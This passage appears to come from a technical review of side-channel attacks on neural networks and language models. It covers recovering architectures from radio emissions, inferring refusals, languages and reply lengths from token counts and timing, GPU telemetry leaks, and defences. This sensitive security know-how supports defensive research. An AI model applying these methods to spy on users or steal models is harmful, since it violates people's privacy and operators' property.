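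The method's performance in a real building would depend on how regular the power draw of inference is. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a building, so they built a model of inference and chose the size of its fluctuations themselves. They assume that inference has no steady rhythm because requests constantly join and leave the batch. They also acknowledge that other equipment with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

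If the decode steps of different servers don't coincide, a meter that measures a whole building's power would be useless for counting the tokens in a reply, because one server's contribution couldn't be distinguished from the others.

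## Architecture recovery from other neural networks

Researchers have recovered much more architectural detail from image-recognition networks than from large language models, in one case with an antenna several metres away. These results suggest that a language model's hyperparameters may leak too, but the observer's task varied greatly between experiments. Some only required picking the right network from a list, while others required working out the layers of a network that had not been profiled.

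### From a microcontroller to a graphics card

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues examined a multilayer perceptron, a simple network made of a few layers of connected units called neurons, running on a small microcontroller, the ARM Cortex-M3. They used power consumption, EM emission and timing to recover the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the number of output classes, the weights and the activation functions, which are simple non-linear functions that follow the layers. They worked these out piece by piece, without a list of known networks. The study appeared at a security conference in 2019 as *CSI NN*.

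A graphics card runs thousands of operations at once, which makes it much harder to follow single neurons. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues looked for whole steps of the calculation instead. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and took 47,000 readings a second. The card finishes each step, such as an activation function, before it starts the next, and the current drops briefly in between. They used one neural network to label each reading with a type of step, and others to estimate each layer's settings.

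Maia and colleagues tested the method on 64 networks not used in training, and it recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of them. They measured error as the edit distance (the number of steps to insert, delete or replace to correct the sequence) divided by the true number of steps. The average error was 0.118 over all 64 networks, and so about 0.31 over the 24 imperfect reconstructions. The method estimated the settings of convolutional layers, the main layers of an image network, correctly 96 to 97% of the time. The observer had to know the size of the input images. The card also had to process a large batch, typically 64 to 96 images, because smaller batches didn't keep it busy enough to give a clear signal.

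Liang and colleagues used an antenna 2 m from the computer and didn't need access to the cable. They identified the layers of two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye, and estimated each layer's settings from its duration. Most layers were still recognisable through a 16 cm drywall partition. But they knew which networks they were measuring. They describe the work as preliminary and give no error rate.

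Choosing a network's architecture from a list is easier than reconstructing it. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) held a probe over the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and trained a classifier to choose among 15 published image networks. It identified the correct network in 99% of 900 test recordings. The test networks had different random weights from the training networks, so the classifier must have recognised the architectures. However, it could only answer with one of the 15 names, and the researchers acknowledge that the attack fails on any other architecture unless the attacker profiles it too. The test by Chaudhuri and colleagues on transformers, the family of networks that includes large language models, had the same limitation, since it included only models they had already profiled.

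### How layers of different shapes help

A convolutional layer slides small filters, called kernels, over an image. Each layer has its own number of kernels, kernel size and stride, which is how far the kernel moves each time. Pooling layers in between shrink the image. The layers therefore differ in duration, and the output of each has to fit the input of the next. Maia and colleagues use the standard formula for the width of a layer's output:

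s_out = ⌊(s_in + 2p − g(k − 1) − 1) / a + 1⌋

Here s_in is the width of the input, k the kernel size, a the stride, p the padding at the edges and g the spacing between the kernel's elements. The brackets mean rounding down. For an input 224 wide, with k = 3, p = 1 and g = 1, a stride of 1 gives an output 224 wide and a stride of 2 gives one 112 wide. If the next layer appears to receive an input about 112 wide, the stride can't be 1 unless there is a pooling layer between the two layers.

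Maia and colleagues first estimated each setting separately. They then searched for the whole numbers closest to these estimates that satisfied such conditions throughout the network, by minimising

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ* is the first estimate of a setting and xᵢ is its final value. The step after a convolution provides another clue, because its duration tends to depend on the size of the convolution's output. Liang and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning by eye. The third convolution of VGG16 lasted about half as long as the second, so they inferred a pooling layer between them, although pooling layers are too short to recognise directly.

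A layer's duration alone can be ambiguous. For one input size, Liang and colleagues found that a layer with 3×3 kernels and a stride of 1 lasted about 14,200 samples with 32 kernels and 27,500 with 64, which are easy to tell apart. With 5×5 kernels and a stride of 2, the same change lengthened the layer only from about 25,500 to 26,150 samples. For a smaller input, 64 kernels of size 3×3 took more than twice as long with a stride of 2 as with a stride of 1, although the larger stride produces only a quarter as many outputs. This could be because deep-learning software chooses between several convolution algorithms. An observer therefore needs a profile of the actual software rather than a duration calculated from the amount of arithmetic.

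### Reconstruction from several metres away

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, the system that gives the most complete reconstruction at a distance. ModelSpy takes a radio recording of a graphics card and returns a sequence of layers with their hyperparameters.

ModelSpy relies on the same effect as the experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which memory accesses change the strength of radio waves that the card constantly emits. Besides the memory clock, Xiao and colleagues name the voltage regulators as a source of these waves. Different layers use the memory in different patterns, which the researchers model as series of sudden steps. To test this, they recorded memory reads and writes with Nvidia's profiling software and compared them with the antenna's signal. The two rose and fell together overall, with small differences that the researchers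 attribute to other activity on the card, such as arithmetic.

They tuned the receiver to 5 GHz, just outside the band that Wi-Fi usually occupies. The memory clocks of all their cards run above 6 GHz, but sudden steps spread a signal over a wide range of frequencies. This explanation is incomplete. In their formula, the strength falls in proportion to the distance from the clock's frequency, so very little should remain 1 GHz away. Some other component may have produced the signal, as in the RTX 4090 experiment.

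Xiao and colleagues used five Nvidia gaming cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. Their receiver and antenna fit in a 20-litre backpack. The team generated 2,820 networks with between 2 and 152 layers. Some were variants of the image networks AlexNet, VGG and ResNet or of the text model BERT. The others were random combinations of layers, including transformers.

Training requires recordings with every moment correctly labeled, which are laborious to make with an antenna. The profiling software supplies labels automatically, so Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy first on memory records from 2,300 networks and then on radio recordings from another 260. They tested it on the remaining 260 networks, none of which had appeared in training, though the same procedure had generated both sets. ModelSpy works on a new architecture only if the training data included that architecture's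 layer types and hyperparameter values.

Further tests used an RTX 3060 Ti and 100 unseen networks for each condition. The default distance was 1 m.

| Condition | Moments with the correct layer type | Correct hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
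| Trained on PyTorch software, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

At 7 m, ModelSpy identified the correct layer type for only 42.3% of moments, and Xiao and colleagues put its working range at 6 m. A preliminary trial with a dish antenna worked from more than 10 m. Changing the software framework reduced accuracy much more than walls did, but training on both PyTorch and TensorFlow largely solved the framework problem. When they trained ModelSpy on one card and tested it on another, it labelled 86 to 92% of moments correctly on average if the cards were from the same generation, but only 70.5% if they were from different generations.

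### What the 97.6% measures

ModelSpy reduces each recording to 10,000 values a second and labels each value with a type of layer, such as convolution or pooling. It labeled 97.6% of the values correctly, averaged over the test set and all five cards. This is ModelSpy's best-known result, but AlphaGalileo's announcement, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, presents it instead as the accuracy with which the team estimated a model's layers.

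Long layers therefore count for more than short ones. Suppose a network has one convolution that lasts 90 ms and nine other layers that last 1 ms each. A method that recognised only the convolution would score 91% while getting nine of the ten layers wrong. In one of the test sets of real recordings that Maia and colleagues used, convolutions accounted for 75% of the readings, so always answering "convolution" would have scored 75%.

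Edit distance is a better measure of how much of the architecture ModelSpy recovered. Xiao and colleagues report an average of 0.14. The test networks had about 15 layers on average, so a typical reconstruction needed about two corrections. Xiao and colleagues also trained Maia and colleagues' method on their own radio recordings. That method labelled 87.1% of moments correctly, but its edit distance was 0.49, or about one correction for every two layers.

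On average, ModelSpy estimated 94.0% of hyperparameters correctly. Because a network has many hyperparameters, ModelSpy will get every one right in far fewer than 94% of networks. If the errors were independent, it would get all the values right in a network with 30 hyperparameters only 16% of the time.

Both groups also rebuilt image networks from their estimates, trained them and compared their accuracy with the originals'. The copies made with ModelSpy came within 1 percentage point. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the architectures match, because different networks can perform equally well. For example, Maia and colleagues' copies of AlexNet scored about 85% on a standard image test, and the original scored 81.7%.

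### Transformers among the test networks

ModelSpy's results cover BERT, a transformer, as well as convolutional networks. The edit distance for BERT variants averaged 0.093, lower than for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For transformer layers, ModelSpy also estimated the width and the number of attention heads, and at least 89.6% of its estimates were correct. These results are the strongest published evidence that an attacker can recover a transformer's hyperparameters with an antenna.

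The experiment doesn't show that width and head count leak separately. In both original versions of BERT, the width is 64 times the number of heads. If the variants kept this ratio, ModelSpy could calculate one from the other. Xiao and colleagues don't list the widths and head counts they used or report a separate accuracy for each of the two.

It is also unclear how ModelSpy separated neighbouring transformer layers. Xiao and colleagues name "Transformer" as one of the labels. If this label covers a whole layer, twelve layers in a row form one continuous stretch, and the labels alone don't show how many layers there are. Convolutional networks rarely have this problem because other steps usually lie between the convolutions. Xiao and colleagues mark attention and feed-forward parts separately in their plots, which would make the layers countable, but they don't say which labels they used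 to score BERT.

BERT processes a whole input in one forward pass, much as a language model does in prefill, and does not generate text. The test therefore provides little evidence about decode steps. Xiao and colleagues also show one recording labelled "Llama" and one labelled "ChatGPT", and argue that ModelSpy could extend to such models. They report no reconstruction for either, so these recordings are not evidence that ModelSpy can recover a large language model's architecture. ChatGPT runs on its provider's servers, so the recording labelled "ChatGPT" presumably comes from an open model of a similar design.

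### What changes when every layer is the same

Most large language models repeat one layer design throughout. No experiment has compared such a model with a convolutional network under the same conditions, so the following differences are inferences from how the two are built.

A language model's depth should be easier to recover because the model runs through its layers again for every token. Alhalawani and colleagues could see all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B with a near-field probe. If an observer overlooks each layer with a probability of 1%, the count for a 32-layer model would be right in about 72% of decode steps, and the most frequent count over a few dozen steps would very probably be the true one. But if the observer always misses the same layer, the rest of the sequence wouldn't expose the error, since a model with 31 identical layers is just as possible as one with 32. In a convolutional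 network, such an error can be detectable because a missing layer can leave two neighbours whose sizes don't fit.

Width and head count should be harder to recover. In a model built like Llama, the number of weights in each part is:

- attention: 2 · d · a · (h + g)
- feed-forward part: 3 · d · f
- output layer: d · V

Here d is the model's width, h the number of attention heads, g the number of key-value heads, a the size of each head, f the width of the feed-forward part and V the vocabulary size. Even if an observer could convert durations into exact weight counts, which requires knowing the precision and the memory bandwidth, they would have three equations for six unknowns. Timing more layers would only repeat the first two equations. In a convolutional network, by contrast, the number of kernels in one layer also affects the duration of the next, so timing each additional layer helps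 check the estimate for the one before it.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. Sixteen layers over 100 decode steps provide 1,600 measurements of the same durations, so the average has one-fortieth the random error of a single measurement if the errors are independent. However, more measurements can't separate two designs with the same weight counts. A model with 32 heads of size 64 and 8 key-value heads has as many attention weights as one of the same width with 16 heads of size 128 and 4 key-value heads. Both also add the same amount to the key-value cache for each token. The model with 32 heads computes twice as many attention scores, so a long prefill might still reveal a difference. The observer could also guess, because designers mostly choose head sizes of 64 or 128.

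The speed of decoding is another obstacle. The ModelSpy recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average, or about 8 ms per layer, because the cards were processing batches of 64 to 784 inputs. ModelSpy uses 10,000 values a second, so it had about 80 per layer. At that rate, it would get five values from a layer of Llama 3.2 1B that takes 0.5 ms, and little more than one from a layer of Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, which takes 0.13 ms. The receiver is fast enough, at 8 million samples a second, but ModelSpy averages every 800 samples into one value, which suppresses much of the noise. An observer who averaged fewer samples would have to remove the noise in another way, perhaps by averaging over many decode steps. The prefill of a long prompt may be an easier target, since its layers last longer and the calculation is closer to the one ModelSpy analysed in BERT.

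## What a token count tells an observer

The number of tokens in a reply can indicate what kind of reply it is, though it doesn't reveal the words. A refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, and a diagnosis with complications may need a longer explanation than a normal test result. An observer who knows what a system is used for can sometimes guess the gist of a reply from its length.

The language of a reply also affects its token count. Developers choose a model's tokens according to how often they occur in a collection of text, and if most of that text is English, words in other languages break into more tokens. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) cites earlier findings that some languages need up to 13 times as many tokens as English for the same content. Even with models built for many languages, some languages need 2.5 times as many.

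### Telling two kinds of reply apart

Suppose a system gives two kinds of reply, A and B, equally often. In this invented example, the token counts of both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, and the mean is 40 for A and 60 for B. An observer who guesses A below 50 tokens and B above 50 will be right with a probability of

Φ((60 − 40) / (2 × 8)) = Φ(1.25) ≈ 0.89

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. The threshold is 1.25 standard deviations from each mean, so about 11% of the replies of each kind fall on the wrong side.

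The observer guesses much less accurately if the distributions overlap more. With means of 40 and 48, the best threshold is 44, and the observer is right only 69% of the time. If the means stay at their original values and the standard deviation doubles to 16, the observer is right 73% of the time.

Unequal base rates are a different problem. If only 5% of replies are of kind B, a threshold of 50 still catches 89% of them, but most of the replies above it are unusually long ones of kind A. Only 31% of the observer's "B" guesses are right. The threshold with the fewest errors is then

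50 + 8² × ln(0.95 / 0.05) / (60 − 40) ≈ 59.4

At this threshold, 79% of the "B" guesses are right, but the observer misses almost half of the B replies. Overall accuracy is 96.9%, little better than the 95% the observer would get by always guessing A.

Guessing is easier when the observer has several replies of the same kind. If the two possible kinds average 40 and 48 tokens, an observer who uses the average length of ten replies guesses correctly 94% of the time, compared with 69% for a single reply. The observer has to know that all ten are of the same kind, which is plausible for a user's language but less so for a series of medical diagnoses.

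### Recognising the language of a translation

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test in detail what output token counts reveal. They assumed an observer on the network who can't decrypt the traffic but can see the size of each request and reply and the time between them. In the translation test, the observer knows the source language and tries to identify the target language.

The raw token count is of little use here because the user can submit a text of any length. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two ratios, output bytes per token and output bytes per input byte. They recorded both for 1,000 sentences in each language, then compared the resulting distributions with those of 50 requests from one user.

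They tested three translation models, Tower, M2M100 and MBart50, with English as the source language. When the observer knew the exact token counts, the average precision (the share of guesses that were right) was between 77% and 83%. For Tower, precision was 82.5% with 50 requests and 48.0% with one. Choosing at random among the nine target languages would be right 11% of the time.

The researchers then used response time instead of the token count. They sent requests from Ohio to a server in Oregon and subtracted the network delay, which they had measured separately. The server handled one request at a time and sent each translation only when it was complete. Average precision was 83.2% for Tower, 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50, so timing worked about as well as exact counts. Results varied widely between languages. The observer always recognised Chinese and Russian, but was right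 only 51.8% of the time for Spanish with Tower and 34.0% for Portuguese with MBart50, because related languages have similar ratios.

Much of this information comes from byte counts rather than the token count. With Tower, the ratio of output bytes to input bytes alone gave a precision of about 70%, and adding the token count raised it to 82.5%. The number of bytes per token alone also gave about 70%, but calculating it requires the size of the reply in bytes. An observer with only an antenna doesn't have that size, so the language results don't apply to an electromagnetic trace unless the observer also records the network traffic.

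### Recognising an answer from its explanation

A second test uses information closer to what an antenna could provide. Zhang and colleagues had models choose one of two answers and then explain the choice. In one task, the model had to say whether two arguments were similar. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, tended to write longer explanations when it answered that the arguments were not similar.

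The observer used a threshold that increased with input length, since longer inputs can lead to longer explanations. The researchers set the threshold with 200 inputs per task and tested it with another 200, half for each answer, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The results depended on the worked examples in the operator's prompt. Some prompts had explanations of equal length for both answers. Others had one-sentence explanations for one answer and three-sentence explanations for the other, which either strengthened or countered the model's own tendency.

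| Explanations in the examples | Average precision over 12 tasks, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|
| One sentence for both answers | 63.1% |
| Three sentences for both answers | 66.7% |
| Unequal, strengthening the model's tendency | 79.2% |
| Unequal, working against it | 55% |

The study's headline precision of above 70% comes from prompts whose examples strengthened the tendency. On five tasks with such prompts, average precision ranged from 72.3% for Llama 3.2 3B to 93.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. These tasks were somewhat easier than the full set, since Gemma 2 9B reached 82.9% on them. An operator whose examples happened to be equal in length would leak much less. In the invented example, 65% accuracy corresponds to means only about 6 tokens apart.

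Timing again gave results close to those from exact token counts when the researchers ran the model on their own computer. With Gemma 2 9B, using timing instead of exact counts lowered average precision by 3.5 percentage points, to 75.8%. The correlation between token count and generation time was at least 0.987 for every model they ran themselves.

For GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers, the correlation between response time and token count was only 0.370, so response time explained about 14% of the variation in token count. The time per token varied by more than a factor of two, probably because the load on the servers changed. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues sent their own requests every minute to measure the service's current speed. They then identified the answer with a precision of 74.7%, again using examples that strengthened the tendency. The method might work less well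 on newer services, where hidden reasoning can account for most of the output.

### Recognising a refusal

A refusal can reveal that a user asked for something the model treats as forbidden. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to detect refusals on a server where the observer and the victim rent separate graphics cards. Part of the victim's model is kept in the server's main memory, either by choice or because the model is too large for its card, so the card exchanges data with that memory while it generates text. The observer's program times its own reads from the same memory. These reads slow down slightly while the victim's model is writing, so the observer can tell how long each reply takes.

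When the researchers fixed the length of each reply, the rank correlation between measured duration and reply length was 0.99. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model ended each reply itself. These figures cover only the runs in which the observer's software could detect where each reply began and ended. With three larger models, the software could do this in six of nine runs.

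Refusals were harder to recognise, and the results differed greatly between models. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of refusals recognised and the share of answers recognised, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.5% balanced accuracy on 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% and 82% in two runs, third run failed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No better than guessing in one run, two runs failed |
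| Mistral 7B | No difference in duration to detect |

Mistral 7B refused only 2 of 22 forbidden requests and answered the others at full length. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals were much shorter than its answers and took 90 to 120 seconds less, but the measurements were too unreliable for the observer to use the difference.

Even with the best result, an observer would make many false accusations, because most users rarely ask for anything forbidden. If the model refused 1% of requests and the observer correctly identified 95.5% of both refusals and answers, only about 18% of the suspected refusals would be real. Many harmless questions also have short answers, which would be harder to distinguish from refusals than the long answers in a test.

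### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The user usually sees only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, but the model generates all of the reasoning token by token. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), a paper on whether customers can check that they are billed for the right number of hidden tokens, gives an example in which a model produced 2,624 reasoning tokens before an answer of a few hundred. A hardware trace would contain a decode step for every reasoning token as well as every answer token.

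The total can therefore be a poor guide to the length of the answer. If the replies in the invented example came after hidden reasoning whose length had a standard deviation of 300 tokens and was unrelated to the kind of reply, the observer would identify the kind of reply correctly only about 51% of the time. Finding where the answer begins would solve the problem, but *SkillWatermark* (2026) notes that an observer of encrypted traffic can't separate the reasoning and answer phases from traffic patterns alone. The decode steps don't show where the answer begins either, because the model does the same work in both phases.

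The length of the reasoning could also reveal how hard the problem was, since a model may reason for longer about harder problems. Neither paper tests whether an observer could use this length to learn what a user asked.

### Estimating length from a shared chip

Nazaraliyev and colleagues estimated length from delays in moving memory pages, without timing the victim's requests or replies. They ran the observer's program and the language model in separate partitions of an Nvidia GH200 chip. When a program on the graphics unit repeatedly reads a page of data from the processor's memory, the chip's driver moves the page closer. All partitions share this driver, so the move takes longer when the language model is also using it.

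The observer's program triggered such moves continuously and recorded the delays. The delays formed one recognisable pattern when the victim's program started and another when it shut down. The longer the model took to process the prompt and write the reply, the later the shutdown pattern appeared. The researchers fitted a straight line to convert that pattern's position in the recording into a number of tokens.

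The average error of 4.6 tokens comes from a test of 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, at a batch size of one. The line explained 92% of the variation in length. The estimate is for the prompt and reply together, so a long question with a short answer can look like a short question with a long answer. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, the average error and the 92% figure imply that the lengths had a standard deviation of only about 20 tokens. The test therefore probably covered a fairly narrow range and gives little evidence about replies of a thousand tokens.

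An error of this size would reduce the observer's success rate in the invented example from 89% to about 84%. If the prompts also varied with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, the success rate would fall to about 67%.

The observer must know which model is running. In a separate test, Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified which of 20 models was running with up to 94% accuracy, or 72% when the training recordings came from another cloud provider's machine. A greater obstacle is that their length estimate relies on the victim's program shutting down after the reply, which does not happen on a server that keeps the model loaded between requests. Nvidia told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, partly because the information is coarse.

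### Channels that expose more than a count

Other side channels can reveal the text itself, or at least its topic. The attack in *I Know What You Said* uses the processor's cache to find which tokens the model has looked up. The reconstructed replies had an average edit distance of 5.2% from the originals, and the reconstructed prompts 17.3%. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, also reconstruct the output of local models from cache traces. Encrypted network traffic reveals less than the cache but more than a total count, because chat services usually send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. *NetEcho* (2025) explains how packet sizes can reveal the number of characters in each token or group of tokens. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, used the sizes and timing of packets to recognise the topics of prompts to 28 models. For many of these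 models, they could find 5 to 20% of the conversations about a sensitive topic such as money laundering without any false alarms. Speculative decoding adds another clue, the number of tokens each pass produces. According to an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, this sequence was enough to identify, more than 75% of the time, which of 50 prompts a user had sent.

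### From a count in a radio signal to a fact about a user

No published electromagnetic experiment has tested what token counts reveal about users. Zhang and colleagues measured response times instead, and Song and colleagues and Nazaraliyev and colleagues ran programs on the victim's machine. Horvath and colleagues used an antenna to make token counts visible, but they chose the counts themselves and did not try to infer anything from them.

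Small counting errors would matter little for this purpose. If the errors in an antenna's counts had a standard deviation of two tokens, the observer in the invented example would still be right about 89% of the time. Natural variation in reply length causes much more error. However, the three-sentence explanations that Zhang and colleagues used had a median of 60 words, while the longest replies that Horvath and colleagues recorded had five tokens.

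The observer would also need to know the task and have a profile of typical reply lengths. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their threshold for input size, which an antenna doesn't measure directly but which the observer could estimate roughly from the duration of the prefill. A slow network would affect response time but not a count of decode steps.

An observer who can already record network traffic would gain little from an antenna, since packet sizes and response times give more information with less effort. An antenna would be most useful for observing a computer that runs a model locally and sends nothing over a network. Such a computer often serves one person at a time, which also makes it easier to match a reply to a user.

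### One request and a whole day

The length of one reply can reveal something about a user, while a machine's total activity mainly reveals information about its operator. A day-long recording could show when customers are most active, whether demand is growing and how much spare capacity the operator has. This doesn't require counting tokens. On one of the computers Song and colleagues tested, the signal was too weak to estimate reply lengths, but they could still detect nine of ten requests.

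An observer also needs the batch size to convert activity into tokens. Six busy hours with decode steps of 25 ms would produce 864,000 tokens with one reply at a time, but more than 27 million with 32 at once. The observer can't learn about any one user from the total, since 10,000 tokens could be a hundred short replies or five long ones.

If the observer can count the replies as well as their tokens, the average length can reveal what share of the replies are of a certain kind, even when many guesses about individual replies would be wrong. In the invented example, an average of 52 tokens means that 60% of the replies are of kind B. With 1,000 replies, random variation would usually change this estimate by no more than 4 percentage points. A competitor might learn this way how often a company's system rejects applications, without knowing the outcome for any particular applicant. But the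 estimate depends on the profile remaining accurate. If an update to the model made every reply two tokens longer, the estimated share would rise by 10 percentage points even though the system's decisions had not changed.

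## From laboratory conditions to services in use, and the defences

All the researchers who tried to learn something from a language model's power use or electromagnetic emissions ran the model themselves. They knew which model it was, chose the inputs and usually decided how much it would write. Zhang and colleagues tested a commercial service, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only by timing its replies over the internet.

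The following table compares the conditions in the main experiments on language models.

| Study | Device and access | Model | Batch | Clock | How the researchers located the computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090, antenna at 25 or 100 cm | Known, Llama 3.2 1B | Mostly 32 or 128 | Default, varied with load | Aligned the recordings afterwards | 1 to 5 tokens |
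| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, probe under the board | Known, Llama 3.2 1B | One reply at a time | Fixed at 1,500 MHz | Electrical signal from modified software | 2 tokens in the main data set |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A40, telemetry | One of a profiled list | Not reported | Not reported | Model ran throughout the recording | Repeated inference for 2 minutes |
| Fu and colleagues, graphics card | A100, telemetry | Known, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | 16 | Not reported | Preset schedule of requests | 8 preset tokens, repeated 20 or 28 times |
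| Fu and colleagues, test board | Programmable chip, power measurement | One operation from Qwen3.5-2B | None | 10 MHz | Preset schedule on the chip | None |

At least one of these conditions made the observer's task harder. The card in the token-counting plots generated 32 replies at a time, whereas a graphics card in someone's home would normally generate one. But an observer of a working service might face an unknown model, a changing batch, a varying clock and no trigger all at once, and no experiment combined these difficulties.

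### What changes in a commercial service

On a server with continuous batching, the number of decode steps doesn't give the length of any one reply. Zhang and colleagues expect response times to remain informative on such servers, because each reply still takes a number of steps that depends on its length. They did not test this, since their server handled one request at a time. Their argument concerns an observer on the network, who can see when one user's reply arrives, whereas an antenna receives the combined signal of the whole batch.

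Large models don't fit on one graphics card. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 GB, more than ten 80 GB cards can hold. None of the experiments in the table spread a model over several cards, but we can infer the likely effects from how operators divide the work. If they split every matrix among eight cards, each card takes part in every layer, so a trace from any one card still contains every decode step. But each card does only about an eighth of the work, so an observer who mistook one card for the whole system would greatly underestimate the model's size.

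Operators can also put different layers on different cards. A trace from one card then shows only that card's layers, and an observer who counted 16 of them would need to know how many other cards there were to find the model's total. The cards may also take turns working on several batches, so that successive bursts from one card belong to different groups of users. If the operator runs prefill and decode on separate machines, an antenna beside a decode machine would not pick up the prefill.

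Neighbouring machines add interfering signals. In the far field, ten identical cards 3 m from an antenna would together deliver slightly more power than a single card 1 m away (10 / 3² ≈ 1.1). A directional antenna could suppress some of these signals, but cards in the same server are too close together for it to separate them much.

Telemetry covers one card at a time, so other cards matter less. Chaudhuri and colleagues ran up to four programs at once on the same card and report only a small loss of accuracy, though their list of profiled models was still short. Fu and colleagues were looking for a much fainter effect, so in one version of their age experiment they removed the card's other partition and reserved memory to prevent any other job from starting beside the victim's.

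Physical access is the other obstacle. A person with an antenna a metre from a server is normally inside the data centre. An employee or maintenance worker might get that close, but an ordinary customer wouldn't. Server cases and racks also contain far more metal than the glass-sided computer in the antenna experiment.

Fu and colleagues confirmed that a customer who rents part of a graphics card can read the power draw of the whole card. But they made their age estimates from an account on the host machine, so they did not show that the full attack works from a rented partition.

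### A single-user device in an exposed place

A small computer that runs a language model locally is much closer to laboratory conditions. Alhalawani and colleagues point to offline medical assistants, legal tools and mental-health companions, which people may choose because their data stays on the device. These devices are often in accessible places, without the physical protection of a data centre. They usually serve one person at a time, and many run models with published weights, which are easier to profile.

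A computer at a clinic's reception desk may be within reach of people who could never enter a data centre. If it has a graphics card, they may be able to recover the architecture of a model running on it without touching it, as Xiao and colleagues did with other neural networks from several metres away. Recovering words would require placing a probe on the board.

Many small computers also contain a graphics processor. Alhalawani and colleagues acknowledge that its higher clock speed and parallel work may make individual tokens harder to recover. But graphics processors do leak information. Horvath and colleagues held a probe over a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer whose chip has no metal cover, and recovered all 288 weights of the first layer of a small image-recognition network. Their method required setting some of the network's inputs to zero, which an attacker couldn't do with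 a language model because the model replaces every token with a fixed list of numbers before the first layer.

### Restricting telemetry

Restricting power and temperature readings to administrators would stop other customers from reading them through software. It would not prevent measurements with a probe, an antenna or a meter on the supply cable.

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose this restriction and suggest showing ordinary users only metrics such as utilisation and memory use. If the card neared its power or temperature limit, users would receive a warning and the card would slow down slightly. The researchers did not test any of this, and the remaining metrics could still reveal information. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights occupies about 16 GB and one with 30 billion about 60 GB, so memory use for the whole card would help an observer tell them apart. A safer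 interface would show each customer only the use of their own partition.

Restricting access has precedents. Newer Nvidia cards often disable the performance counters that earlier attacks relied on, or reserve them for administrators. On CPUs, the PLATYPUS attack recovered encryption keys from power readings that any program could access. According to Fu and colleagues, its disclosure led Linux developers to restrict access to those readings.

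Reducing the number of readings would protect less than blocking them. The age experiment relied on time differences of about 1.1 seconds, which even a sensor that updates twice a second could detect. An observer who can make the victim's model repeat the work more often can also lengthen the difference. Recognising a model from its average power over two minutes requires even less detail.

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that Nvidia responded to *Energon* by offering to acknowledge them on its product security page and approving publication of their findings. The company's advice to disable telemetry covers confidential computing as well as MIG, but leaves each operator to decide whether to follow it. Nvidia also said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Fu and colleagues recommend that cloud operators treat the power reading of the whole card as customer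 data.

Restricting only power and temperature readings would leave other software channels open. Fu and colleagues cite an attack that identifies a neighbour's language model from readings of data flow between the card and the computer, and another that infers sequence lengths from delays between MIG partitions. The second doesn't need sensor readings, so disabling telemetry wouldn't stop it.

### Shielding

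Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without software changes, but they did not test it. Their weight experiment gives only a rough idea of how a weaker signal affects an attack. One million recordings at 25 cm without glass gave better results than two million at 100 cm through glass, but the distance and the glass changed together, so it's unclear how much the glass contributed. Ordinary building materials may offer little protection, since ModelSpy lost only about one percentage point of accuracy through a concrete wall.

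The benefit of shielding also depends on whether the observer can repeat the measurement. Suppose a metal case reduces the signal's amplitude to a tenth and leaves the receiver's noise unchanged. Averaging N recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √N, so the observer would need 100 times as many recordings to make up for the loss. An attack that needed 2 million recordings of 10 ms each, or less than six hours in total, would then need 200 million, or about 23 days. Someone trying to recover the model's weights might accept that delay, but someone trying to read a single reply can't repeat the measurement.

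Shielding a working computer completely is hard because air and cables have to pass through the metal box, and signals can leave through the openings and along the cables. Shielding also does not prevent measurements by a current probe on the supply cable outside the case or through telemetry.

The case protects the computer against a probe on the board only as long as the attacker can't open it. Alhalawani and colleagues list shielding and enclosures among possible defences, but didn't test them either. For a device in a public place, a lock or a sensor that switches it off when someone opens the case might help more than the shielding.

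### Hiding the number of tokens

If every reply takes the same number of decode steps, an observer can learn nothing from the count. Zhang and colleagues considered padding all replies to the longest expected length and calculated the average performance overhead for their translation models. It would be 93% for Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, and about 13% for M2M100 and MBart50, whose token counts differ less between languages.

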